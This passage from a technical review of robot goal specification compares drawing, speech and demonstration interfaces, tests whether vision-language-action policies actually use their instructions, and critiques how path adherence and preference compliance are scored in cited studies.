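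The policies trained with L2D2 did about as well as those trained by remote control and better than those from the other two drawing methods. But the researchers tested each policy only ten times, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also pooled all 12 people's examples to train one policy per method and task, so the results can't show how well a robot would learn from one person's drawings.

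Part of L2D2's time saving comes from setting up the scene rather than from drawing. In the other three conditions, users had to move the objects by hand before each example, while L2D2 moved them in the picture. Mehta and colleagues believe this is why users rated L2D2 as less effort than every alternative. Timing the resets separately would have shown how much of the saving came from avoiding them. This advantage applies to teaching, where a physical demonstration requires the objects to be put in place, but not when a user wants a trained robot to move one mug now, because nothing on the table needs rearranging before the user draws.

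Users particularly disliked giving heights for RT-Trajectory, with comments such as "specifying the height of keypoints is not clear". Wrong heights made the robot miss the block or fail to turn the spoon. Heights had improved the overall success rate in Gu and colleagues' tests, but novices may not be able to supply this extra information. S2S asks for a second view instead of heights, but people's two drawings of the same path often didn't line up.

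This version of RT-Trajectory was also much simpler than the original. It used 160 demonstrations of the experiment's tasks to learn to interpret drawings, whereas the original learned from a large collection of tasks. S2S needed the same 160 demonstrations. Recording them would take 80 minutes at 30 seconds each, and the users' times don't include this. L2D2 calibrates its conversion automatically, so the comparison understates its advantage in this respect.

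Eight of the 12 participants preferred drawing to remote control. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because at least eight would pick drawing about one time in five if everyone chose at random. Eleven of the 12 preferred L2D2 to the other two drawing methods, which is much stronger evidence.

Skipping the physical demonstrations altogether to save more time can hurt performance. In a separate experiment with experts, policies trained only on drawings were significantly worse at lifting a cube and pushing a bowl than policies trained on 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations.

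### Practice, corrections and omissions

Spoken instructions take little time to give, but mistakes in speech recognition can force users to repeat them. In *Sketching Robot Programs On the Fly*, Porfirio, Stegner and colleagues (2023) first tried a speech-only prototype with five people, who programmed a simulated household robot. The participants took 67.4 seconds per task on average, excluding one task that a participant never finished, and used the "undo" or "reset" command about 1.5 times per task. They gave the prototype a System Usability Scale (SUS) score of 77.

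After this test, the researchers added drawing and named the new system Tabula. The user says the main part of the task, such as "when I arrive, bring in the groceries", and draws the robot's route through the rooms on a floor plan. Software then fills in steps the user didn't mention, such as picking the groceries up, so the user has less to say but has to know what the software will assume.

Stegner, Hwang and colleagues tested Tabula with 21 people in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (2024). The training included 26 minutes of tutorial videos, with pauses for practice, before participants worked on four scenarios. The videos alone average 6.5 minutes per scenario, nearly six times as long as the speech prototype's average task. Even after this training, 11 people reported a gap between understanding the rules and using them. Participants had to delete the recording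 and start again if they misspoke or the system misrecognized their speech.

Tabula's average SUS score was 69.9, compared with 77 for the prototype, but this difference doesn't show that drawing made the system worse. Only five people rated the prototype, and their scores varied so much that the standard error is 8 points, more than the difference between the two averages. The tasks and training also differed.

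Users may need training before they can demonstrate a long task that they have to break into reusable parts. In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022) found that participants failed to teach a robot such tasks correctly unless they had watched a video of an expert teaching exactly the same task. A video of a similar task wasn't enough. If an expert has to record a lesson for every task, demonstrations take more time and effort than the user's own part suggests.

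Corrections can take up even more of the time. Iwanaga and colleagues asked ten people to make a mobile robot grasp five objects, including a drink can, a bunch of flowers and a power adapter. With the sketch interface, the user drew a path on the floor and then a C-shaped mark around the object to show how the gripper should close on it. With the conventional interface, the user moved the robot's parts using on-screen buttons.

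Users rated the sketch interface lower than the buttons on every NASA-TLX workload scale except frustration, but the buttons were slightly faster and more successful on average. The difference may come from two time-consuming steps in the sketch sessions. Recordings show that driving the robot into position took 27% to 59% of the time, apparently because users needed several instructions to get it there. For the disc and the power adapter, adjusting the grasp the software inferred from the drawing took about half the time, so more accurate software could save users time on those objects without any change to the format. Sketches were already faster and more successful for the adapter, which needed a complicated grasp.

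*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reviews this study alongside systems for collecting demonstrations and concludes that their results don't establish a common ranking for precision or ease of use.

Earlier experiments in this field similarly left some of the user's time and effort unrecorded. Gu and colleagues tried drawing after drawing until one worked, and a user at home would also have to spend time redrawing and watching each failure. In Chen, Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, the person who steered the robot with short commands had to pay attention for the whole run, even though each command was quick to give.

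People in a hurry also leave things out. Iwanaga and colleagues gave 33 people 30 seconds to draw each of 27 instructions on a picture from the robot's camera. One task was to pull a drawer out by about 10 centimetres, and only about 27% wrote the distance down. With the other drawings, a robot would have to guess how far to pull. When the task was to put an object somewhere or hand it to a person, about half of the drawings had the destination circled. Only around 5% of the participants drew the object as it would be after the move, which is what a goal sketch requires.

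### Successful runs per minute

Dividing the success rate by the user's time gives a rough measure of what a minute of effort achieves. Vanc and colleagues provide the figures needed to do this for three ways of giving a demonstration: guiding the arm by hand, steering it with a joystick, and steering it with hand movements tracked by a sensor. Eight people demonstrated three tasks with each method, and the robot replayed nearly every recording at least three times. The simplest task was to pick up a peg and drop it into a bowl.

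The number of successes per minute of demonstration is 60s/t, where s is the success rate and t is the length of the demonstration in seconds. For hand guidance, this is 60 × 0.88/17.4 ≈ 3.0.

| Method | Success rate | Time per demonstration | Successes per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | 88.0% | 17.4 s | 3.0 |
| Joystick | 99.2% | 26.1 s | 2.3 |
| Hand movements | 92.7% | 38.2 s | 1.5 |

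Hand guidance produces the most successes per minute, although it has the lowest success rate. Its lead is larger on the hardest task, wrapping a cable around a fixture, because it was both the fastest and the most successful method there. It achieved 1.5 successes per minute on that task, compared with 0.5 for the joystick and 0.4 for hand movements.

This calculation assumes that the user gives a new demonstration for every run. If the user records the peg task once and the robot repeats it 100 times, the joystick takes 9 more seconds in total and avoids about 11 failures. The choice of format may also depend on workload. On scales from 1 to 7, the joystick had the lowest average physical demand, at 1.57, but its mental demand was 3.86, compared with 1.71 for guiding by hand.

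The calculation also treats a failure as costing nothing beyond the demonstration itself. Suppose the user has to spend c seconds putting things right after each failure and then demonstrates again. The expected time for one success is

t/s + c(1 − s)/s.

When recovering from a failure takes no time (c = 0), hand guidance takes 19.8 seconds per success and the joystick takes 26.3. The two are equal when c is about 51 seconds, and the joystick is the better choice above that. Hand guidance is therefore better if a failure only means picking up a dropped peg, but not if it means cleaning coffee out of a keyboard, which takes much longer than 51 seconds.

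## When the robot errs, was the goal unclear or was it ignored?

When a robot puts a mug on the wrong side of a notebook, the instruction may have been unclear, or the robot may have ignored a clear one. Suppose half of all users want the mug to the left of the notebook and half want it to the right. One policy follows whatever the sentence specifies and guesses the rest. Another always puts the mug on the left, because the operators in its training data did. If neither policy ever drops the mug, both succeed half the time when the sentence doesn't specify a side. When the sentence does specify a side, the first policy always succeeds, while the second still succeeds half the time.

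| Instruction | Policy that uses the instruction | Policy that always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug to the left [or right] of the notebook" | 100% | 50% |
| "Put the mug by the notebook" | 50% | 50% |

Three of the four combinations succeed half the time. An experimenter who sees only the 50% success rate can't tell whether users should word their instructions more clearly, the policy needs more training, or both. High success rates can mislead too. If every user in the test happens to want the mug on the left, the second policy succeeds every time without using the sentence.

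The test described earlier, which changes the specification and leaves the scene alone, tells the two policies apart.

### Deleting the instruction

The simplest change is to give the robot no instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with three VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks.

| Policy | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal only |
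|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The last column covers ten tasks that share one scene. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is about what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieved. In the rest of LIBERO, the arrangement of objects often shows which task is intended, so a policy can do well without reading the instruction.

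Information theory explains why training allows this. Let A be the robot's action, L the instruction and S the scene. The mutual information between action and instruction, given the scene, is

I(A; L | S) = H(L | S) − H(L | S, A) ≤ H(L | S).

*LangForce* (2026) points out that H(L | S), the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known, is close to zero when each training scene appears with only one instruction. The instruction can then add almost nothing to what the scene already predicts about the recorded actions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) adds that the training loss of a policy using only the camera is at most H(L | S) higher than that of a policy that also reads the instruction. If 99% of the recordings of a scene have one instruction and 1% have another, that limit is 0.08 bits. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the training loss very little,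 though the bound doesn't prove that every policy will ignore it.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions for ten VLAs and found that success fell by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than for most other changes, such as moving the camera. A policy can tolerate rewording because it understands language well or because it ignores language. When they removed the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object, which supports the second explanation. Fei and colleagues report a large drop only on long tasks and suggest that these need more guidance. The figures from Fang and colleagues don't fit that explanation, since OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 94.5% to 85.0% on long tasks but from 97.9% to 10.0% in the shared scene.

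Researchers can also replace the instruction with nonsense. In *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a robot received "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx" instead of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket, and it made nearly the same movements as it had with the real instruction. It also reached for the dressing's usual place after the experimenters had taken the bottle away.

However, a large drop in performance without an instruction doesn't prove that a policy follows instructions. The policy may do worse just because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. π0's performance dropped far more than π0.5's without an instruction, but π0 was no better at following new instructions.

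### Asking for a different task

A swap test keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction to another task the robot could do there. For example, Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in view. Success fell almost to zero. In one run, the robot picked up the soup when asked for butter.

The success rate alone still doesn't show whether the robot ignored the new instruction, because it might understand the instruction and fail to carry it out. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual position, even though the instruction was the same. Fang and colleagues therefore recorded which task the robot attempted. They wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and counted how often the robot touched the object in the new instruction and how often it completed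 the new task. They made the same two counts for the task the robot had learned in that scene.

| Policy | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in more than three quarters of the trials, so it was physically capable but was doing the wrong task. The touch figures are less clear. On one group of tasks, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and the old one in 37.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so the robot must sometimes have touched both, and some of the contacts may have been accidental. Fifteen of the 50 tasks also involve objects that were not in the policies' LIBERO training, so failures on those tasks may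 come from an unfamiliar word.

Two further experiments show that the policies had more information than they used. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene, the average rate of completing the new task doubled, from 20% to 40%, with the same sentences. Part of that gain may come from having fewer objects to confuse. The other experiment left the scene alone and exaggerated the effect of the instruction. At each step, the computer calculates the action a_L that the policy would take with the instruction and the action a₀ that it would take without one, and the robot performs

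a₀ + ω(a_L − a₀).

With ω = 1 this is the policy's usual action, and a larger ω pushes it further in the direction the instruction suggests. π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained network without language supplied a₀. The instructions stayed the same, so clearer wording can't explain these gains.

### Changing the instruction partway through

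Even on the shared-scene tasks, where policies did badly without an instruction, a policy may need the instruction only to get started. Once the robot is holding a bowl over a plate, the camera image shows what it is doing.

*ReSteer* tested this by changing the instruction during the run. Chen, Tian and colleagues started the robot on one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, then switched to the instruction for another. They varied the switch point in five-step increments up to step 100 and ran each combination ten times. The steerability score, which is the average success rate on the new task, was 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.295 for *MolmoAct* and 0.403 for π0.5. All three had success rates over 0.9 when the instruction stayed the same.

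*ReSteer* also defines steerability for individual states, meaning the positions of the robot and objects at a given moment. Let Sᵢ be the set of states from which the policy completes task i with at least some chosen probability α. A state in Sᵢ is steerable from i to j if the policy completes j with probability at least α after the instruction changes to j. The steerability coverage ratio is the share of usable states that are steerable in both directions:

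SCR = |S_steerable both ways| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|.

If the policy can complete at least one of two tasks from 100 states, and can be steered to complete either task from 30 of those states, the coverage ratio is 30%. The published scores of 0.252 to 0.403 are average success rates, not coverage ratios.

This definition doesn't separate ignored instructions from missing skills. For a policy that sees only the current image and instruction, switching instructions in the middle of a run is the same as starting fresh from that state, so a steerable state is one from which the policy can complete both tasks. Chen, Tian and colleagues describe steerability as a stricter condition, but their formulas for the two success probabilities are identical. A robot holding a wine bottle might understand a new request for the bowl but fail because it never learned to put the bottle down.

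To look at the instruction's influence separately, they calculate the conditional mutual information for a single state s:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L).

The computer samples actions under each instruction and compares how much they vary overall with how much they vary once the instruction is known. The robot doesn't have to finish the task. In the mug task with two equally likely instructions, suppose the policy goes left 90% of the time when told "left" and 10% of the time when told "right". Uncertainty about the action is 1 bit overall and 0.47 bits once the instruction is known, so I is 0.53 bits. If the policy instead goes left 90% of the time under either instruction, I is zero.

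A policy that goes the wrong way 90% of the time also has 0.53 bits, so the measure shows that an instruction affects the robot's actions but not that the robot obeys it. Chen, Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a high value as necessary but not sufficient for steerability. Their proof assumes that the two instructions call for noticeably different actions in any steerable state, which isn't always true. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" both begin with picking up the bowl, so a perfectly obedient policy would have a value near zero until it had picked up the bowl. The measure still tracks the steerability score fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 across models and above 0.9 among versions of π0.5.

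### Why policies stop listening, and a remedy

*ReSteer* attributes the problem to how people collect training data. Operators record each task from start to finish under one instruction. The same state therefore almost never appears under two different instructions, especially late in a task, so the policy has little data from which to learn to change course at that point.

Two checks support this account. In the first, a simple classifier used only the policy's visual features to identify which of ten tasks a robot was doing, with 95.8% accuracy. The second used one scene and two instructions, and a classifier couldn't tell the instructions apart before the robot grasped anything but could afterwards. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that even small differences between recordings, such as a shifted camera or a new background, can reveal the task, and proposes removing these cues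 during training.

*ReSteer* creates the missing examples. The program finds states where the instruction has little influence and looks in another task's recordings for a nearby state at the same stage (before grasping, carrying or placing). It joins the two states with a short movement, and the robot then continues with the other task. After training on these transitions, the policy practises switching tasks and trains again on its own successful attempts.

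In simulation, the transitions alone raised π0.5's steerability score by 8.8 percentage points, and the full method raised it by 10 or 11 (the paper gives both figures). About half of the switches still failed with the full method. The largest gains came from late switches, where the original policy was most likely to continue its first task.

On a real robot arm in a kitchen scene, the reported success rate after a switch was 7% for the original π0.5, 33% after training on ordinary demonstrations and 73% with the added transitions. The results listed for five individual switches average 24%, 40% and 84%, so the order holds but the exact rates are uncertain. The original π0.5 completed only about a fifth of the single tasks, so many of its failures probably had little to do with ignoring a switch. The other two versions completed 85% to 90% of single tasks, so comparing them is more informative.

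### Do policies ignore pictures too?

Most of these experiments changed only language. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the same test for goal images. It used nine image generators to produce pictures of the finished scene. The generators differed in how often their pictures showed the right object moved to the right place, so a policy that uses its goal image should do better with the more accurate generators.

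One policy, a version of the Octo model, had learned from either a goal image or a sentence in each training example. With only the image, it succeeded 15.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on which generator made the image. With the correct sentence added, the range narrowed to 45.3% to 49.3%. The policy mostly ignored the image once it had a sentence, so a user who added a photo to show the exact spot would probably gain little.

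Even when given a real image of the finished scene, the robot succeeded in only 36.2% of trials. Adding the sentence raised this to 50.1%. The image already showed which object had moved and where, so the sentence presumably helped because the policy was better at using sentences, not because the image left the goal unclear.

A different policy, GR-MG, did use its goal images. Although it also received the instruction, its success rate ranged from 50.3% to 73.1% depending on which generator made the images. With the instruction alone it succeeded in 59.0% of trials, so the worst images lowered its success rate. Whether a robot ignores a goal image therefore depends on the policy as well as the format.

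*Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis et al., 2024) tested four models on instructions that mix words and pictures, such as "put the [picture of a letter] on the [picture of a block]", removing either the words or the pictures. Without the pictures, this instruction reads "put the on the", which wouldn't tell a person which objects to use. Yet on the easiest level, two of the models did just as well without the pictures as with them, at 64.8% compared with 63.9%, and at 67.1% in both cases. The other two each lost about 20 percentage points. Removing the words lowered the scores of all four much more. The first two models thus often succeeded with an instruction that didn't identify the objects.

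The bowl experiment in *MolmoAct* was a kind of swap test for drawn paths, since the new line had to redirect a robot that was heading for the other bowl. *AnyUser* includes a channel-removal test with drawn instructions. None of these studies tests a goal sketch. A simple test would leave the table unchanged, give the robot a drawing with the mug on the left and then one with the mug on the right, and check whether the robot changes direction. Two photographs could be used to test goal images in the same way.

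Restating a goal in another format can also help, such as the pixel positions that Chen, Bhatia and colleagues used for objects the policy couldn't recognise by name. If a person would have understood the name, the policy was at fault, but if there were several identical objects, the position supplied information the name lacked. Success could improve similarly in both cases.

### Putting a person in the robot's place

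Some experiments, called Wizard of Oz studies, avoid the policy's errors by having a hidden person interpret the user's input. Materna, Kapinus and colleagues used one in *Simplified Industrial Robot Programming* to compare five ways of giving input: a touch-sensitive table, a touch screen, hand gestures, a handheld pointing device, and moving the robot's arm by hand. An operator in another room watched the 39 participants through cameras and produced the system's responses, while the participants thought they were programming a robot.

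The researchers also controlled how often the system misunderstood. Each task required ten choices, such as an object or a place to put it. A program deliberately misinterpreted none of them for one group of 13 people, one for another group and three for the last, and the participants had to step back and correct each mistake. These are the average times for the pick-and-place task:

| Input | No errors | 1 error in 10 | 3 errors in 10 |
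|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | 28.0 s | 33.7 s | 40.9 s |
| Pointing device | 28.8 s | 32.3 s | 43.9 s |
| Touch screen | 32.8 s | 41.2 s | 52.3 s |
| Touch table | 34.7 s | 37.4 s | 47.5 s |
| Robot arm | 43.7 s | 60.6 s | 75.3 s |

Because every input method had the same number of errors, unreliable recognition can't explain why gestures were faster than moving the arm. Three errors added about 13 seconds when participants used gestures and about 32 seconds when they moved the arm. Participants' preferences after the experiment didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

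This design doesn't measure how clearly people conveyed their goals. Everyone did the same steps in the same order, so the operator could know what a participant was supposed to choose, and the program determined when the system would make an error. The study also left out speech, goal images and drawings. Participants mostly used the arm to point at things, although in the assembly task they also used it to show how two parts fit together.

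Measuring clarity requires a reader who doesn't know the goal. An experimenter could assign each user one of the 16 spots for the mug and collect a sentence, a photograph or a sketch. Another person would then see only that specification and the robot's starting view, and mark where the mug should go. The policy would receive the same input. Suppose the human readers choose the right spot 90% of the time and the policy heads for it 50% of the time. Applying the formula used earlier for eight goals to these 16, the readers recovered 3.1 of the 4 bits and the policy 1.0. At least 2.1 bits were therefore in the specification but did not affect where the policy went. If the readers had also been right only 50% of the time, the specification would be the more likely problem.

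People given the same specification as the policy can mark the spot they think it means. Recording where the robot heads, instead of whether it succeeds, keeps clumsy grasping from affecting the result. A second group should see the scene without any specification, because people can guess a good deal from a table with one obvious empty place. Having several people read each specification would also help to separate an ambiguous drawing from a careless reader.

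Human accuracy is a useful upper reference, but a policy could exceed it. A person may find it hard to judge a list of pixel coordinates or the height colours on a drawn path, while a policy can learn to read both exactly. None of the policy tests above includes human readers, so their results can show that a robot ignored its instructions but not how much a better reader would have understood.

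## Does the robot do the task in the way the user wanted?

An experimenter has to look at how the robot moved and score that separately from the result. A success rate or a photograph of the finished scene can't show whether the robot carried the mug around the laptop, as the user wanted, or over it.

### Two scores for one run

Suppose a robot attempts the mug task 100 times. It delivers the mug in 80 runs and goes around the laptop in 70. Based on these totals alone, it could have done both in anywhere from 50 to 70 runs. Researchers therefore have to decide how to count a run in which the robot takes the right route and then drops the mug.

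Let Gₙ be 1 if run n completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Let dₙ, a number from 0 to 1, be how well the robot followed the user's preference in that run. One option is to average dₙ over all N runs. The other is to give failed runs no credit:

(1/N) Σ Gₙ dₙ.

This second score can never exceed the success rate. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average dₙ among completed runs.

The choice of measure can change a result greatly. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that had learned two preferences on other tasks but had not yet practised the new one. It followed both preferences in 62.5% of runs, completed the task in 33.8%, and completed the task while following both preferences in 29.4%. The first figure shows that the preferences were influencing the policy, but the last is closer to what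 a user would care about.

### How closely does a robot follow a drawn line?

*AnyUser* scores how the robot does a task by comparing its path with a line the user drew. The user draws the line on a photograph of the room and may add a few words, such as "wipe countertop avoiding plant". Software splits the line into pieces, starting a new one wherever the line turns by more than 30 degrees or runs for more than about half a metre. For each piece, a network selects one of seven actions: move forward, turn 45 or 90 degrees left or right, check the space under an obstacle, or cover an area.

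Trained evaluators judged each run on task completion and strict path adherence. A task counted as complete if the robot achieved the task's main purpose, such as mopping the marked floor, even if it strayed a little from the line. For strict path adherence, the robot had to complete the task and stay within a band around the line, for example 25 cm to either side for mopping and 5 cm for wiping a table. The main results come from simulated homes. The last column below divides the adherence score by the completion score.

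| Corners in the drawing | Completed | Completed and stayed near the line | Share of completed tasks that stayed near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 84% |
| 3 to 5 | 60.2% | 47.9% | 80% |
| 6 or more | 46.7% | 33.5% | 72% |

Adherence falls on longer drawings mostly because of tasks that the robot didn't finish. But even when it finished, it strayed from the line more often on long drawings than on short ones. Small position errors seem to accumulate. In an audit of failures on long drawings, 58.1% occurred in the last third of the pieces. About half of the failures came from misreading the scene or matching the drawing to it incorrectly, and about a fifth came from drift while the robot was moving.

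"Strict" adherence may be less strict than it sounds. On long drawings, the robot executed 84.4% of pieces successfully, and 76.9% of those stayed close to their intended shape. A drawing with six corners has at least seven pieces. If errors were independent, the robot would get all seven right only about 5% of the time, far less than the reported 33.5%. Either the errors cluster in a few bad runs, or the whole-task score allows some pieces to fail the stricter local check.

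The width of the band matters too. A band of 25 cm on either side is reasonable for a mop but too generous for the mug. If the user drew a line 15 cm from the edge of the laptop, the robot could carry the mug over the laptop, 10 cm inside that edge, and still pass. With a 5 cm band, it would fail. An adherence rate should therefore be read together with its tolerance, since a narrower band would lower the rate for the same movements.

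Some of the reported precision is doubtful. The captions of two charts describe the error bars as "simulated standard error" that reflects expected variability. Error bars normally come from the measured spread of results, so these don't show how much the results would vary in a repeat. The text still treats their small size as evidence of low variance. The overall completion rates also differ between tables, with 60.9% for the full system in one and 74.2% for a nearly identical system in another. The 74.2% figure fits its own breakdown by length only if about 96% of the drawings were short.

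The drop from short to long drawings is large enough to remain credible, but differences of a point or two are too small to be. For example, smaller turns and steps raised adherence on long drawings from 33.5% to 35.4% and lowered completion from 46.7% to 45.6%. Finer control could plausibly improve adherence while reducing completion, since it adds steps in which something can go wrong, but these results can't establish that.

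### Taking the drawing away

*AnyUser* also reports what happened when the network lost one of its inputs. These figures cover all scenes and lengths.

| Input removed | Completed | Completed and stayed near the line | Share of completed tasks that stayed near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 48.4% | 79% |
| User's words | 59.4% | 47.1% | 79% |
| Live camera view | 58.7% | 47.2% | 80% |
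| Photograph | 41.3% | 28.4% | 69% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 20.2% | 63% |

Removing the user's words barely changed adherence, but removing the drawing cut it by more than half. The second and last rows are the closest these experiments come to comparing two goal formats on whether the robot does the task the way the user wanted. Adherence was 47.1% with a photograph and a drawing, and 20.2% with a photograph and words.

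This comparison is unfair to language. Evaluators measured adherence against the drawn line, so the robot with only words had to reproduce a line it had not seen. The words were also meant to accompany a drawing. "Wipe countertop avoiding plant" relies on the line to show the route, which someone who couldn't draw would have described more fully. And *AnyUser* doesn't report retraining the network for each set of inputs, so the network may have learned to rely on drawings and then been tested without them.

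The robot stayed near the unseen line in 63% of the tasks it completed, which is also surprising. The tasks it could complete without the drawing may have been mostly simple, with an obvious route and a wide band around it. Alternatively, the network may still have received the route as numbers. The system's standard text prompt has slots for the length of each piece of the line and the angle of each turn, which software fills in from the drawing. These slots may have stayed filled when the experimenters removed the drawing.

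### Four groups of users

In a separate study, 32 people used the system to instruct one real robot to mop the floor around a table and another to wipe part of a table while avoiding a cup. An expert observer rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's path matched the drawing.

| Group | People | Specification time | Attempts per task | Completed | Match to drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technical familiarity | 7 | 49.8 s | 1.2 | 96.4% | 4.4 |
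| Told to use drawings only | 8 | 55.1 s | 1.3 | 93.8% | 4.2 |
| Aged 65 to 80 | 10 | 62.5 s | 1.5 | 90.0% | 4.0 |
| Low technical literacy | 7 | 68.3 s | 1.7 | 85.7% | 3.8 |

Everyone could produce a usable drawing in about a minute, and people who could not add words did nearly as well as the first group. But the completion rates rest on few runs. Seven people doing two tasks once each would make 14 runs, which cannot give a rate of 96.4%. All four rates are possible if each person made four runs, perhaps by doing each task twice. The best group would then have succeeded in 27 of 28 runs and the worst in 24.

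Like the ratings of goal sketches, the observer's rating measures only whether the robot followed the drawing. Participants also rated their own confidence, with group averages from 3.7 to 4.5. However, the experimenters had chosen both tasks, so participants could not judge whether the robot had mopped the way they would have liked at home.

The introduction to *AnyUser* makes the stronger claim that 92% of elderly participants specified cleaning tasks within three attempts, compared with 48% using an ordinary tablet interface. The user study had ten elderly participants, so neither percentage is possible, and its description mentions no tablet comparison. The study therefore supports the claim that people can use the system, but not that it is better than a tablet interface.

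### "Pick by handle" and 36 other preferences

A user can also state the means in words. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark for this on top of LIBERO's simulated tasks. The robot receives a task and a preference in the same text prompt, such as putting a mug on a plate and picking it up by the handle. There are 37 preferences of three types:

- 8 motion preferences, such as "slow down" or "move higher"
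- 14 skill preferences, such as "pick by handle" or "push instead of pick-and-put"
- 15 user-profile preferences, such as "prefer red objects" or "prefer sour sauces"

The motion and skill preferences are mostly about how the robot does the task, while the profile preferences are usually about the end state. For example, a user who prefers sour sauces wants a different bottle in the basket.

Each type needs its own test. For motion, a program calculates quantities such as speed or distance from the robot's path. For skills, the program checks key points in the movement, and a vision-language model checks images for details such as whether the gripper held the handle. For profiles, the program records which objects the robot handled. Every run then gets a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. Preference satisfaction is the average label, with failed runs counting as 0, as in the second formula above.

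Li and colleagues tested six VLAs that had no training on these preferences:

| Policy | Motion: completed | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: completed | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: completed | Profile: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 24.4% | 100% | 25.0% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| π0-FAST | 80.0% | 27.6% | 73.1% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 90.0% | 20.7% | 76.9% | 11.5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
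| UniVLA | 90.0% | 10.2% | 71.8% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 7.3% | 64.1% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| SmolVLA | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 completed every skill task and nearly every motion task, but its satisfaction was only about 25%. It is tempting to conclude that the robot followed the preference in a quarter of its runs. The scores don't show that. A policy would get the same 25% if every successful run had the label 1/4, and Li and colleagues don't define what that label means. They describe how reviewers checked the labels and resolved disagreements, but not how much compliance earns a quarter.

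The second explanation fits the scores better. Both of π0.5's scores are exactly a quarter of its success rates, and so are π0-FAST's score on skills and SmolVLA's on motion. Four such matches would be unlikely if a varying share of runs had complied fully, but would follow if every completed run had received a quarter. Finishing the task doesn't guarantee a quarter, though, because UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT average much less than that per completed run, so some of their completed runs must have scored 0.

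Whatever the label means, π0.5 usually didn't follow the way the prompt asked for the task to be done when it completed the task. Its completed runs had an average label of 1/4, so at most a third of them can have had a label of 3/4 or 1. If a third had 3/4, the rest would all need to have 0.

The reported results don't show how much of the remaining satisfaction came from the prompt, because a robot will sometimes move straight or grasp a mug by its handle without being asked. Li and colleagues also ran the policies without preferences but report only success rates for those runs. Scoring them for satisfaction would have shown how often each policy complied by accident.

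Stating a preference about how to do a task can also make the robot less likely to complete it. OpenVLA-OFT completed 91.2% of tasks without a preference, compared with 70.0% with a motion preference and 64.1% with a skill preference. SmolVLA's completion rate fell from 60.0% to 16.7% with a motion preference and 0% with a skill preference. The extra sentence may hurt the performance of a policy trained only on short task descriptions.

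For the profile preferences, the satisfaction score equals the completion score for all six policies, so reporting both adds no information. This is expected if choosing the wrong object already counts as failing the task. The benchmark's combined satisfaction score for all preferences is best ignored, because for four of the policies it is higher than each of the three scores it should summarise.

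### Does training on preferences help?

Li and colleagues then trained π0.5 on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour. On familiar tasks and layouts, satisfaction rose to 85.4% for motion and 76.7% for skills. The robot completed 78.9% of skill tasks, down from 100%, but nearly always followed the preference in those it completed.

In new layouts, with the same tasks and preferences, overall completion fell from 85.0% to 37.5% and satisfaction from 82.5% to 28.4%. The average label of a completed run, which is satisfaction divided by completion, fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Completion fell more sharply, by over half, so the main problem in new layouts was finishing the task.

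The high scores in familiar layouts also don't prove that the robot learned what the preferences mean, since a policy can ignore a preference, just as it can ignore a task instruction, when the scene alone indicates what to do. One experiment tested this more directly by training a policy on two preferences together and on one of them alone, then testing it on the other alone. The policy completed 37.5% of the tasks and had a satisfaction score of zero. In the opposite test, a policy that had learned two preferences separately followed both together in 25.0% of runs.

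People often imply a preference instead of stating it. In another set of prompts, the user says the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, and the robot should infer that it has to use the handle. The policy trained only on preferences scored 42.6% for satisfaction on these prompts. A policy trained on both preference tasks and ordinary LIBERO tasks scored 70.1%, but it completed only 66.9% of motion-preference tasks, while the first policy completed 90.0%.

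All these scores depend on automatic judgments in simulation. Li and colleagues report that their vision-language models failed less than 23% of the time at each stage that used them, so there could still be many errors. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but none of them gave a robot their own preference and judged whether it complied.

### Low or high, near or far

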